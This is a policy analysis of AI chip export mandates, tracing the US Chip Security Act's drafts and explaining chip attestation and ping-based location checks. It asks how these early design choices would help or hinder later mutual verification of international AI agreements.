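# How Early Design Choices in National AI Chip Mandates Affect Later Mutual Verification

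## What a chip mandate is for and what mutual verification needs

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the leading seller is the American company Nvidia. Governments already restrict who may buy these chips. Some now want a *chip mandate*, a national law or rule requiring a way to check where AI chips are or how their owners use them. The US Chip Security Act, for example, would require location checks on exported chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the act in early December 2026 for inclusion in the final annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according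 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

*Mutual verification* is an arrangement in which two or more states can each check the others' compliance without trusting their word. AI has no such arrangement yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that international proposals to govern computing power were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026. If one of them became an agreement, its negotiators would have to deal with millions of existing chips that manufacturers had built to satisfy some country's export law.

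### Why governments control AI chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules to keep China from acquiring chips for its military modernisation. BIS widened them a year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts. Chips make a better target for controls than data or algorithms because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, a supplier can refuse a sale, and operations per second give a rough measure of what a buyer could do. The supply chain is also narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines.

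An export authorisation, usually a licence, allows a chip to go to a particular place and user, and may carry conditions. Text published in the Federal Register in January 2026 caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

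*Diversion* is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. He says consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026 because it judged the risk of diversion there unacceptable.

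Export controls are weakest after the sale. They assume that somebody can confirm who uses a chip and notice when it leaves through a third country, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do either. Site visits help, but determined smugglers can stage what inspectors see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators shipped the real machines to China and filled the racks with non-working replicas bearing the right labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law-firm assistant during the inspection.

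### How a chip proves its identity

Modern AI chips contain a secret number that is much harder to copy than a sticker. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, each chip receives a *device key*, a secret signing key unique to that chip. A matching public key lets anyone check signatures made with the secret one, but does not let them produce any. The maker then issues a certificate, a short file stating that this public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model, and signs the file with a master key of its own.
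2. When the chip powers on, its *root of trust* starts first. This is the small part of the chip that holds the secret key and vouches for everything loaded afterwards. It computes a digital fingerprint of the *firmware*, the low-level software that controls the chip beneath the operating system and driver.
3. A *verifier*, the party or server that will judge the evidence, sends a challenge: a random number that it has never used before.
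4. The chip signs the challenge together with the firmware fingerprint, using the device key, and returns the signed reply with its certificate.
5. The verifier checks the maker's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the reply. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent and looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved firmware.

The fresh number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer. Without the certificate, anyone could generate a key on a laptop and pass the laptop off as a chip. The resulting signed statement of the device's identity and the software it runs is called an *attestation*.

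An attestation shows that something holding the right key has just replied. It does not show what the chip has been computing or where the chip is, so a location check also times the reply. The attestation can be trusted only if the key stays inside the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify key extraction as the main security problem for remote location checks, because whoever holds the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

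The verifier also relies on the maker. It assumes that the maker certified only real chips and kept no copy of their secret keys, and that the approved firmware reports accurately. A government checking chips from a company under its own law may find these assumptions reasonable.

### One government's check and a check between rivals

| | Export mandate | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | One government, or firms acting for it | Each state checks the other |
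| Likely cheater | Smugglers, front companies, dishonest buyers | A state with its own intelligence services and chip engineers |
| What the checker can trust | The maker, the keys, its own servers | Only what it can examine or secure for itself |
| Question | Is this chip where its licence allows? | Did both sides keep within the agreed limits? |

An export mandate can succeed without stopping all smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. They also expect export-control verification to serve as a trial run for AI agreements, which is plausible for procedures such as inspecting a data centre or reconciling an inventory. Trust in the maker is less likely to carry over, because a rival has no reason to share it.

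China's treatment of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, illustrates the difficulty. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, citing claims by American experts that such chips could track their users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the episode. It shows a government acting on suspicion of an American chip before any law required the chip to contain a tracking function, though it is not evidence that a backdoor existed. American officials would presumably be no more willing to accept a certificate signed by Huawei, China's main AI chip designer.

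*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party under scrutiny the prover and the party it must convince the verifier. In an agreement between rivals, each state is both. The internet standard for attestation, as described in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), also separates the verifier, which judges the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on that judgement. Under an export mandate, a government may be content to act on a judgement from the chipmaker's server. A rival state that did so would be taking the other side's word, which mutual verification is meant to avoid.

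### Five tests for a mechanism

From the rival's position one can derive five questions to put to any part of a chip mandate.

1. **Can the rival inspect the mechanism?** Baker and colleagues suggest that states agree on monitoring devices with the same simple, open design on both sides, scan them, and take a random sample apart. Doing this to an AI chip is far harder, since the security circuits share the silicon with a very complex commercial product. Some researchers try to avoid the problem altogether: *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering raw evidence of how a cluster is working without any processor that both sides have to trust.

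2. **Can either side forge or block the evidence?** The chip's owner might extract a device key, or simply pull the plug. The maker, or a government leaning on it, might certify a key that sits in no chip at all, so custody of the keys matters as much as their strength. Silence is awkward too. CSIS notes that large operators rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no internet connection. A missing reply can prompt an export officer to send an inspector, but between rivals it can start a quarrel that nobody is able to settle.

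3. **Does the evidence reveal more than the agreement needs?** Verification methods that leak secrets have historically been hard for states to accept. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which chips tolerable, recalling that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and training methods are far more sensitive, and for those they want tests that release little beyond a verdict of pass or fail. An export mandate can ask for more, because its subject is a customer who may have to accept the terms to get the chips.

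4. **Does it cover both sides' chips?** A mandate on American exports leaves out the chips that American companies run at home, and it leaves out Chinese designs. An agreement has to bring known data centres under monitoring, catch new chips as they leave the factory and find the ones that somebody has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company. Of the rest it could attribute 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. A cheating state will use whichever pool nobody watches, so excellent evidence about exported chips does little to make up for none about the others.

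5. **Can it measure what the agreement limits?** An agreement might cap the calculation that goes into training a model, or forbid wide release before safety tests. Location answers neither question. CSIS observes that a chip in Singapore could be working for an American university or for a Chinese military contractor. Scher and Thiergart treat finding the chips as a first step, after which a data centre would have to account for its chip-hours and show that too few remain unexplained for a violation. The hardware for that is much further off: Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation among the least mature mechanisms and among those a treaty would need most.

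A location check that runs on American chips and reports to American servers could do badly on most of these tests and still catch smugglers, so the legislators who require it have no immediate reason to notice its shortcomings.

### How a design choice becomes fixed

Firmware updates can repair some faults in chips already sold, but Baker and colleagues stress that flaws in the hardware itself are usually permanent, as is firmware stored in read-only memory. Replacing the chips is possible in principle, but they calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Epoch counts about five times as many frontier chips. Breakdowns will not renew the stock either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. New generations of chips displace old ones, but slowly. Ansari cites an estimate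 that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips carried it.

Institutions and contracts also form around the first design. Because BIS is short of money and staff, Avellar and Grunewald expect exporters, chipmakers and accredited auditors to do much of the checking. Each would build databases, train people and sign contracts to fit the first rule, and so would have something to lose if it changed. Export law already produces such arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the rule of November 2026, exporters who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that certain later uses will need authorisation, and that BIS expects these exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres screen customers.

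The cost of silicon is easier to judge than how tightly this would bind a chip mandate. Governments do reverse their policies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025. BIS had never enforced that scheme, so few habits or contracts can have depended on it, yet its formal removal still came about eighteen months after it was announced. A mandate with several years of working servers and registries behind it would be harder to undo.

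It helps to sort choices by what undoing them would take:

- *Irreversible* choices are those that no later decision can change in a chip already sold, such as leaving out a protected circuit for the device key.
- *Costly to reverse* means that change is possible but needs new equipment, years of work or the consent of parties who profit from the present arrangement. Moving a chip registry from a company to an international body would be of this kind.
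- *Cheap to reverse* covers what one party can alter with an ordinary software update or a change to a rule, such as how often a chip must answer a challenge.

The grade depends on when the question comes up. Adding a circuit to a chip that is still being designed may cost little, but CSIS estimates that major design changes take two to three years from concept to validation, and a circuit cannot be added once the chip is sold. A government can still place new legal duties on the chip's owner after the sale. Under the November rule, for example, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes.

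Mutual verification would still be possible after an irreversible mistake in the chip. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, and only one relies on features inside AI chips. The others rely on separate devices, such as network taps and power sensors, or on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of an add-on security processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. States that had to rely on such devices would still need to build and vet them together and allow them into each other's data centres.

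## What the US Chip Security Act requires, draft by draft

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released the final wording of the Chip Security Act. The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 includes the act and two other measures on China's access to advanced chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for all three measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval leaders needed, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed minimally.

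Until the wording is published, the closest guide is an amendment that the act's House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan), drafted for the defence bill in June 2026. Even a minimal change to that text could matter, because several of its effects on mutual verification depend on single words such as "may" and "direct".

### How the text changed

The first version, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (May 2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a means of location verification on every covered chip before it was exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. Licence holders would have had to report promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens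 to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treats the two as one proposal, except that the Senate version gives the Defense Department a role in assessing further mechanisms.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text dated 15 July 2025, roughly doubled the deadline and added a list of acceptable mechanisms. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, reworked the text as a draft addition to that year's defence bill, but the act did not become law.

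The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. A later text, dated 28 June, appears in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

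In November a scandal gave the bill another push. The scandal arose from a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, already faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China.

| Text | First requirement due | Accepted mechanisms | Record of chips and users | Later mechanisms |
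|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill and Senate companion, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification, by any technology | Optional; licence holders supply data | Study within 1 year, covering workload verification (Senate: with the Defense Department); Commerce *must* require what it finds appropriate within 2 more years |
| Draft of July 2025 | 1 year | Audits, company statements, pings, other ways to verify location | Optional; licence holders supply data | Study within 2 years; Commerce *must* act within 2 more |
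| Draft of August 2025 | 1 year | As in July | As in July, with a drafters' query about what the record is | As in July |
| House committee text, March 2026 | 1 year | A choice of about four, including audits and pings | Optional; firms without a licence also supply data | Study within 2 years; Commerce *may* act within 2 more |
| Amendment of June 2026 | 1 year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 | Audits, company statements, pings, other proof that a chip has not gone astray | Optional; anyone from designer to distributor may have to supply data | Study within 2 years, then yearly for 3 years; Commerce *may* act within 2 years of a study |

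If the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce would recommend mechanisms to Congress around July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027 under the June timetable. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal experience, calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also notes that these periods are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

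### What each mechanism would leave behind

Under the first bill, exporters had to see that a chip was "outfitted" with a mechanism. From July 2025 onwards a mechanism has to "secure" the chip, and it need not be in the chip at all. The June amendment accepts any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable (an American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal);
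- ping-based checks, in which a *landmark server*, a server at a known place, times a chip's signed replies to bound the chip's distance;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not illegally reached a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds.

Commerce could therefore carry out the act in full without any chip gaining the ability to prove its location. The choice seems to have remained after the December negotiations, since Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

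China would have little reason to trust an American cloud company's statement about its own chips. The June text calls such a statement an "attestation", but it comes from the company rather than the chip, and a rival state has no independent way to test it. Audits would be more useful for later mutual verification, since data-centre owners would already be used to letting inspectors in. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not come at short notice, as nuclear inspections can, so a cheat could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. That is a fair reading of the clause, although Commerce could require surprise visits in its own rule. Ping-based checks would give later verification the most to build on, since they need chips that can sign a challenge and servers that can time the answer.

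The June amendment also lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. This is sensible against smuggling, because the government can ask for more where it expects more diversion. But a later agreement would have to work with chips that have different mechanisms. American cloud companies could probably satisfy the rule with statements about their data centres abroad, which hold some of the chips a rival would most want to examine. Commerce could avoid this problem by accepting the statements for export purposes while still asking that the chips be able to respond to a ping. The extra cost should be modest where that needs only software or firmware.

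The drafts also changed what triggers a company's duty to report. Under the 2025 texts, a company had to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong. The March 2026 committee text required a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, after a reasonable time for checking and repair. This suits mutual verification better because someone has to explain a missing confirmation before it leads to an accusation. In June the drafters weakened the provision by changing "includes" to "may include", which made the requirement an optional part of the final rule.

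### What happened to workload verification

*Workload verification* means checking what kind of calculation a chip is doing, such as training a model or answering users' questions. The May 2025 bill directed the Commerce Department to study it. The phrase was gone by August, and the renumbering in the July draft suggests it was deleted in July, although that draft runs deleted and replacement text together.

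Commerce could still study workload checks. The June amendment has it examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation, which could easily include checking workloads. If Commerce then judged such a check to be an appropriate enhancement, the amendment would let it require one. But Commerce no longer has to study these checks, and with many other studies to write, it could leave this one out. A company that dislikes the idea could also point out that Congress removed it.

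A second deletion may matter more. Through August 2025 the drafts let Commerce look for mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate, and checking compliance with an AI agreement would have qualified. The June amendment gives six purposes instead:

- compliance with export law;
- detection of illegal diversion;
- tracking of smuggling intermediaries;
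- American technology leadership;
- orderly implementation;
- response to industry feedback.

Commerce would have to justify a mutual verification mechanism as contributing to one of these. Restoring the earlier phrase would require no additional hardware or staff.

Concern about remote access is the most plausible route back to collecting evidence about workloads. The initial study in the June amendment covers mechanisms that detect whether somebody has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip. Commerce's rule of November 2026 already restricts some uses of chips in foreign data centres, and Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill, aims to keep Chinese AI firms from renting advanced chips abroad. A government that limits who may use a chip remotely, and for what, will sooner or later want evidence about the chip's workload. But it would want that evidence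 about foreign customers, and the resulting tool might give Washington more detail than a rival could accept.

Commerce's authority to require enhancements may also be time-limited. It may require them "not later than two years after" it completes a study, and the studies are due two, three, four and five years after enactment. On a strict reading, the last opportunity would end seven years after enactment, around December 2033. Ansari's upper estimate of four years to develop on-chip metering fits within that period only if the work starts early.

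At least one of the deletions was good for mutual verification. The 2025 bill would also have required Commerce to study ways of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included disabling them remotely. That item was dropped along with workload verification. Few rivals would agree to rely on a monitoring function that the other side could also use to disable their chips.

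### A record that Commerce may keep

In every version Commerce *may* maintain a record of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. It never has to. The drafters themselves were unsure about the provision. In August 2025 they left a bracketed question in the text: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" (The same draft made a report on the first study due a year before the study itself.)

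The June 2026 amendment widened Commerce's power to collect the data. The 2025 text let it demand the data only from licence holders. The amendment would let it ask anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip that is going abroad. Companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, would have no duty to secure them, but Commerce could still ask them for what it needed to maintain the record, including the kind of factory counts an agreement would need.

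Rehman argues that Congress should make the record compulsory, since it would help current enforcement and could prove very useful for checking a treaty. The case is strong because missing years would be hard to recover. Commerce can start a record at any time, so the decision not to keep one counts as easy to reverse under the grades set out earlier. But officials would have to reconstruct the missing years from invoices and customs files, and some intermediaries would have closed by then.

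Even if the record were compulsory, it would not be enough to verify an agreement as the text is now drafted. The text does not require serial numbers or device keys, and without them an inspector could not match a database entry to a physical chip. It also specifies the *current* end-user, so a record-keeper could comply by overwriting the previous one, whereas an agreement would need the whole chain of owners. Both faults are easy to fix at the start.

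A rival might suspect Commerce of editing the record. Commerce could address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the record each year. The fingerprint need not reveal anything about the contents, and the rival could later use it to check whether anyone had changed old entries. To check whether the entries were true in the first place, the rival would have to choose some and inspect the chips in person.

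### Orders that the act declines to give

The drafts since July 2025 contain *rules of construction*, clauses that tell officials and judges how to read the rest of the text. Three of those in the June amendment bear directly on mutual verification. Under these rules, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to (1) require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a set area, (2) require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or (3) apply the section's requirements to chips inside the United States.

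On its face, the clause prevents people from arguing that the act requires Commerce to do these things. The June text uses "direct" and the August 2025 draft uses "requiring", which means much the same. The clause does not forbid Commerce from doing them. Congress can withhold a power by writing that an official "may not" do something, or that nothing in the act "authorizes" it, but the drafters used neither phrase. Whether Commerce has the power to do these things depends on the rest of the section and on other export law, and the answer differs for each.

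**Hardware changes.** The definition of a chip security mechanism still includes hardware-enabled ones, so Commerce seems to have the power to require hardware changes. The first rule could hardly do so, because it must rely on techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and redesigning a chip takes time. A later enhancement could. In 2025 the drafters declined to require any "hardware-based" location check, but in June 2026 they narrowed that exemption to checks that need physical changes. Commerce might therefore require a check that uses a secret key already present in the silicon, since the exemption would not cover it.

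The first rule covers verifying whether a chip has been diverted, which doesn't give Commerce authority to require a kill switch. Commerce would have to rely on the later enhancements, which may serve to prevent unauthorised use, or on its general power over export licences. A court might consider either argument a stretch, given how plainly Congress signalled its reluctance. But the clause gives Chinese officials no promise that the United States will never require a kill switch, and Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has separately proposed operating licences for chips. A flat prohibition would reassure a rival more, but it would remove an enforcement option that some in Congress may want to keep.

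The clause could also get in the way of computation meters, which mutual verification needs. It covers any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. If a meter slowed a chip slightly, the chip's maker would no doubt say that the clause covered it.

For chips in the United States, the distinction between declining and forbidding makes little practical difference. The section's main duty applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so there is no power over domestic chips for the clause to preserve or remove. Commerce would need another statute to require the same of an American data centre. Companies could still volunteer, and the text does not prevent Commerce from adding a domestic chip to its record if the owner supplies the details.

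Lawsuits are unlikely to settle these questions. The June amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action. So Commerce's reading would largely stand, though Congress and the companies could press the department to change it.

### Chips on one side only

As an export mandate, the act would produce almost no evidence about chips inside the United States or China, though for different reasons in each country.

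The larger omission on the American side is domestic chips, because American developers could most easily break a limit on training by using them. The gap is more legal than technical. If a manufacturer builds the mechanism into firmware and sells the same model at home and abroad, domestic chips will have it too, though their owners will have no reason to use it. A later law or treaty could then require that the function be switched on, which would cost far less than fitting new equipment.

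Chinese-designed chips are harder for the act to reach. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article opposing the bill, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. None of them would carry a mechanism because of the act. The 2025 drafts let Commerce use a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. The June 2026 text kept only a general reference to existing powers. The change probably does little harm to mutual verification, because an American rule could make it illegal to ship a Chinese chip but could hardly make Huawei co-operate with an American landmark server.

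Several further groups fall outside:

- Chips already abroad stay exempt unless they move again. With a final rule in December 2027, this would include most of what the industry exports during 2027.
- Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres are exempt, although a determined buyer can put gaming cards to work in bulk.
- Central processors are exempt, and so are the switch chips that route traffic in a network. Switches would interest an inspector, because their traffic gives some indication of how many processors are working together.

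Commerce may also waive the requirements if three conditions all hold: the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness, they conflict with national security, and Commerce's other powers have not dealt with the volume of foreign chips that are not covered. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice.

No other state appears to have a comparable mandate. Malaysia's planned disclosure of GPU imports is the closest, but it would place a duty on data centre operators and would not require checks on individual chips. It could still provide a second government's records, which the American act lacks. If Commerce recorded the chips that left for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded the chips that arrived, the two governments could compare their lists. Negotiators could test such a comparison between friendly states long before asking China to join one.

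### Industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

The companies' first complaint was that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall. That objection is now much weaker. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors. This makes it difficult to argue that nobody can build a location check, though it does not prove that one can withstand a determined smuggler.

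The sponsors had already conceded this point in the bill's text. The list of alternatives lets an exporter comply by audit if the electronic methods work poorly, and the June amendment requires Commerce to assess feasibility and cost before it writes a rule. These concessions probably helped the bill through Congress, but they also allow a chip to leave the country with no mechanism in it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has a different concern, that the mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities in American chips. The drafters responded with the rule of construction on cybersecurity and a study of each later method's weaknesses. In August 2025 the rule covered any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's security, but by June 2026 it covered only those that would "meaningfully" undermine it. The concern is as relevant to a rival as to a customer, since both would be running chips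 with a channel they did not design.

The Townhall article compares the risk of lost sales to what happened after 1998, when its author voted as a congressman to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. He fears that chip buyers will also turn away from American products and be hard to win back. The sponsors respond that reliable checks could let the government permit larger and quicker shipments to friendly countries, an argument that has been in the bill since 2025. The June amendment has Commerce recommend such relaxations to Congress but does not oblige anyone to grant them. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the security case in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing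 that if America is to export advanced chips at all, it needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

The satellite comparison is imperfect. Congress put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, whereas this act would add a check to sales that go ahead, and some customers may accept the check to get the better chip. But the risk of losing customers matters for mutual verification, because when a buyer switches to a supplier with no mechanism, nobody can check the chips it buys. A mandate that required less reporting to Washington might eventually yield evidence about more chips, if fewer customers found it intrusive and switched.

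Neither side has put a convincing figure on the cost to companies. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, examined the committee text on 1 May 2026. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), it expects the Commerce Department's BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 each per year. That comes to $12 million over 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

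The office also concludes that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than the statutory threshold of $214 million a year. This conclusion covers only firms that need no export licence but must answer Commerce's requests for information. The office does not count requirements attached to a licence as mandates, because nobody has a right to an export licence. Its conclusion therefore excludes the cost of developing a mechanism, running servers and auditing data centres.

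The ten staff in the estimate would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress, but the estimate includes nobody to run landmark servers, inspect data centres or maintain the optional record. This fits Avellar and Grunewald's expectation that private firms will do much of the checking. Those firms would keep the evidence in whatever form suited them. If Commerce wants that evidence to be useful in a later agreement, the final rule due in 2027 would be the easiest place to set a common format and require companies to preserve the underlying data.

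## How a location check works and what Nvidia has deployed

The underlying data from a ping-based check are small: a random number, a chip's signature on it and two readings of a clock.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares this method with other ways of locating a chip. It advises against relying on satellite positioning, because the signals are weak inside data centres and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since a cheater can route traffic through a machine in another country. Timing is harder to fake because signals take longer to travel farther.

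### From a random number to a distance

An unsigned outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and adds practical detail to the IAPS method. A location check times the challenge and signed reply of an ordinary attestation, and could run as follows.

1. The landmark picks a fresh random number, notes the time on its own clock and sends the number to the machine that holds the AI chip.
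2. The machine's central processor passes the number to the AI chip. Most AI chips cannot handle the exchange alone, so the central processor acts as a messenger.
3. The AI chip signs the number with its device key, and the central processor sends the signed reply back.
4. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks it as in any attestation.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest round trip. Congestion can only slow a signal down, so one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is near.

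A cheat cannot reply early, because nobody can sign a number before seeing it. Putting the central processor in Singapore and the AI chip in Shanghai does not help either if the AI chip has to sign every number, because each number would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

The landmark then computes the maximum distance:

d ≤ v·t / 2

Here d is the distance between landmark and chip, t is the round-trip time, and v is a speed that the signal cannot exceed. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. The safe choice for v is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A round trip of 6 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 km of the landmark.

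If the landmark is in Singapore, a 6-millisecond reply rules out both mainland China, which is about 2,200 km away at its nearest point, and the Chinese island of Hainan, which is a little under 2,000 km away.

The 900 km figure uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which no equipment can beat. Light in a glass fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, and using that speed would shrink the figure to 600 km. But a cheat could send the signal part of the way by radio or laser, which are faster than fibre, and reply sooner than the calculation allows.

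| Round trip | Maximum distance, vacuum speed | Maximum distance, fibre speed | Does the vacuum figure rule out mainland China from Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 14 ms | 2,100 km | 1,400 km | Yes, narrowly |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | No, though the fibre figure would |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | No |

However, the safe figure clears fewer of the chips that are where they should be. After testing it on real ping times, IAPS thought it might fail to clear nearby chips in more than half of cases. In one of IAPS's examples, a chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and so outside China. At vacuum speed, the chip could be up to 1,400 km away, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The Tokyo chip would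 therefore fail the check unless the operator added a closer landmark. A chip that was actually in Shanghai had a one-way time of 24.24 milliseconds, which is too slow to pass at either speed.

The time the chip takes to sign also counts towards t. Every 10 milliseconds of signing adds 1,500 km to the maximum distance, which makes the result less precise but cannot make a distant chip look near. Subtracting a typical signing time from t would be safe only if no cheater could sign faster. Any rule that relies on pings should therefore specify how fast a chip must sign.

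### Why delay seldom gives an address

The 900 km circle around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra. If a licence allows the chip only in Singapore, a 6-millisecond reply cannot show that the owner has complied. Even a 1-millisecond reply would not rule out southern Malaysia, which is just across the strait.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The unsigned outline cites studies with errors of around 100 km, one using 80 landmarks in Europe and another using 450 in the United States. IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are dense and well placed.

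Such fine estimates usually replace the physical limit with a measured one. In the outline's version, landmarks ping one another across known distances, and the limit is a curve that about 95% of the results fall below. This works well against an owner with an ordinary internet connection, but one with a faster line than those the landmarks measured can appear closer than he is. IAPS estimates that renting *dark fibre*, spare optical cable for private use, over the 100 km or so from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Dark fibre cannot carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum, which is a good reason to use that speed as the limit for any result a rival state might dispute.

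Slow replies are hard to interpret because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far from Seoul. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel more than 53,000 km and back in that time, so the delay is compatible with any location on Earth. A slow reply therefore doesn't rule out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there either. The outline recommends repeating the measurement over hours or days and raising an alarm only if the suspicious results persist.

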